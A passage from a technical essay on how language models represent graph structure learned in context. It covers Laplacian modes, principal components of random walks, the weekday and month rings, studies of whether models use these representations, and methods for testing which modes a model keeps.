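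The theorem behind the comparison assumes minimum sizes for the components and doesn't show that the model minimises anything. A simpler process would also lower the energy. Suppose the words start with orthogonal vectors of equal length, and the model adds to each word the average vector of its two neighbours on the ring. This multiplies the strength of wave $k$ by $(1+\cos(2\pi k/10))^2$, which is 3.27 for $k=1$, 1.71 for $k=2$ and 0.04 for $k=4$, so one round of mixing is enough to make the smooth modes the strongest. Karkada and colleagues suggest another mechanism, in which the model effectively counts co-occurrences in the prompt and factorises the resulting table.

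The grid shows that the cause of a particular shape can be hard to identify. In Llama's representation, the middle of the grid was wider than the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since a random walk visits the inner words more often. But Karkada and colleagues derived a similar distortion from their theory for any grid with open edges. The smoothest modes also stretch the middle. On a line of four nodes, the slowest wave places the nodes at 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap is 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. Prompts in which every word occurs equally often could test whether frequency adds to the distortion.

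When a model already has a strong graph for a set of words, it keeps that graph. Park and colleagues placed the seven days of the week on a new ring, in which neighbours were not consecutive days. The first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. The model nevertheless learned to predict neighbours on the new ring, and the energy fell mainly in the third and fourth components.

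The days of the week show why both rings fit side by side. Suppose the new ring joins days that are two apart, from Monday to Wednesday to Friday and so on. Its smoothest pair of modes is then the ordinary week's most jagged pair, $k=3$. A model that represents both rings would have strong waves at $k=1$ and $k=3$ and a weak one at $k=2$. This would look like distortion if compared only with the ordinary week, but it would result from keeping the leading modes of two different graphs.

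### Representations that later text does not use

A model can represent a graph without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* reports experiments with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on lines and grids of 16 or 25 words. When the random walk was in the model's own unfinished response, the models usually continued it with a valid word. They often failed when the same walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The energy of the representations was about the same in both cases, and if anything slightly better in the user's message.

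In a harder task, the model had to infer a rule. After the walk, the prompt gave examples that paired each word with the word two steps below it on the grid, and the model had to complete a new example. On the 4 × 4 grid, the open models reached about 40%. Some of them exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The words' representations reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than during the walk.

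Four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) did better on lines, where they had some success, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. The researchers could not inspect these models' activations, so it is unknown whether the smooth modes were absent or present but unused.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, changing the six dimensions that represent character counts changed the line breaks. A mode's retained strength therefore shows whether it is available in a layer, but testing whether the model relies on it requires an intervention.

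### Waves without a calendar

Principal component analysis finds waves in almost any sequence whose neighbouring points are close together. A random walk makes this clear. Take 150 points, each a random step of length one from the last, in so many dimensions that all the steps are practically at right angles to one another. If $D$ is the matrix that turns the points into their steps, then $D^\top D$ is the Laplacian $L$ of a line graph that joins each point to the next. Because the steps are orthogonal, the Gram matrix of the points, after subtracting their average, is the inverse of $L$ on the non-constant modes. The retained strengths are

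$$r_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = 2 - 2\cos\frac{\pi k}{150}.$$

The principal components of the random walk are exactly the modes of the line, with the slowest wave first. The first accounts for 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Plotting one against another gives smooth curves, although every step was random. The first six components hold 91% of the variance, while Gurnee and colleagues measured 95% for their 150 character counts. The random walk needs twelve components to reach 95%, twice as many as the character counts. But even a random walk concentrates most of its variance in a few components, so the interventions are much better evidence than the dimension count.

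The same problem affects the months. A twelve-step random walk that returns to its starting point has a Gram matrix equal to the inverse of the ring's Laplacian. The next table compares the resulting strengths with those predicted from exponential co-occurrence.

| Waves $k$ | Closed random walk | Exponential co-occurrence, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
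| 4 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The resemblance arises because, for exponential similarities on a ring, the table of similarities is proportional to the inverse of $L + \epsilon I$. At $\sigma = 1$, $\epsilon$ is only 0.03, so $L + \epsilon I$ is close to $L$. The difference is larger when the similarity is narrower. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the second harmonic is 0.44 times as strong as the first.

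The month circle still reflects real structure, since the random walk visits the months in calendar order and a model has to learn which months are neighbours. Once it has, sine-shaped components follow almost automatically, and so does their decline in strength from slow waves to fast ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such plots can mislead, so they also measured the energy and changed the components directly.

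### How to test for a kept mode

The pentagon of independent features in the toy autoencoder showed why a test needs a graph chosen in advance. Randomly reassigning the concept names shows how much agreement with that graph to expect by chance. The seven days of the week can lie around a circle in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so a circle in random order has one chance in 360 of following the week. Someone who searched several hundred random circles would therefore expect to find about one in the right order.

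Shuffling works less well for the weaker waves, because it spreads the strength of the main circle over all the modes. With exponential strengths, the average over the eleven non-constant modes is 0.30 of the circle's strength. The second harmonic has 0.29, so it falls just below the shuffled average even though it is present exactly as predicted. A fairer comparison removes the circle first, which leaves nine modes with an average strength of 0.14, half that of the second harmonic.

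Some patterns match the calendar by coincidence. The names of the four months from September to December all end in "ber". If a model had a single feature for this ending, 70% of the feature's variance among the months would fall on the $k=1$ pair, because the four months are consecutive. But the feature has only one dimension, so it would strengthen one wave of the pair and leave the other at zero. The total for each pair is the best summary of a ring, but checking that both waves of a pair are about equally strong helps to expose such coincidences.

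Probably no mode in a language model has a strength of exactly zero, either. Each month has its own associations, such as the verb meaning of "May", and these add roughly the same amount to the strength of every wave. A wave counts as dropped only if its strength does not exceed this floor. Part of the floor comes from the particular prompts. To reduce that part, one can compute $u_k^\top E_1E_2^\top u_k$ instead of the usual strength, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the embeddings from two separate sets of prompts. Variation that differs between the two sets then averages out, but the word's permanent associations still contribute.

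Finding out why a mode is missing would require measuring its strength at many checkpoints of the same model and in models of different widths. None of the studies described above does this for the months, the years or any other concept graph. Park and colleagues followed the energy as the prompt grew, which leaves the weights unchanged, and when they compared larger and smaller models, they did not measure individual modes beyond the first few components.

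*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 32 public checkpoints each of OLMo-2-7B and three Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It studies the readout, the matrix that converts the last hidden state into scores for the next token. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and broad word categories from WordNet became decodable from its rows at that stage, so some semantic structure appears very early. The paper describes these changes with a sparse dictionary instead of graph eigenvectors, so its results do not show whether smooth modes came before jagged ones, but the same checkpoints could be used to test this.

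They also found that hidden states contained grammatical information, such as whether a subject was singular or plural, before the readout reflected it. A wave could likewise appear in the hidden states earlier than in the readout, so its learning time would depend on which we measured.
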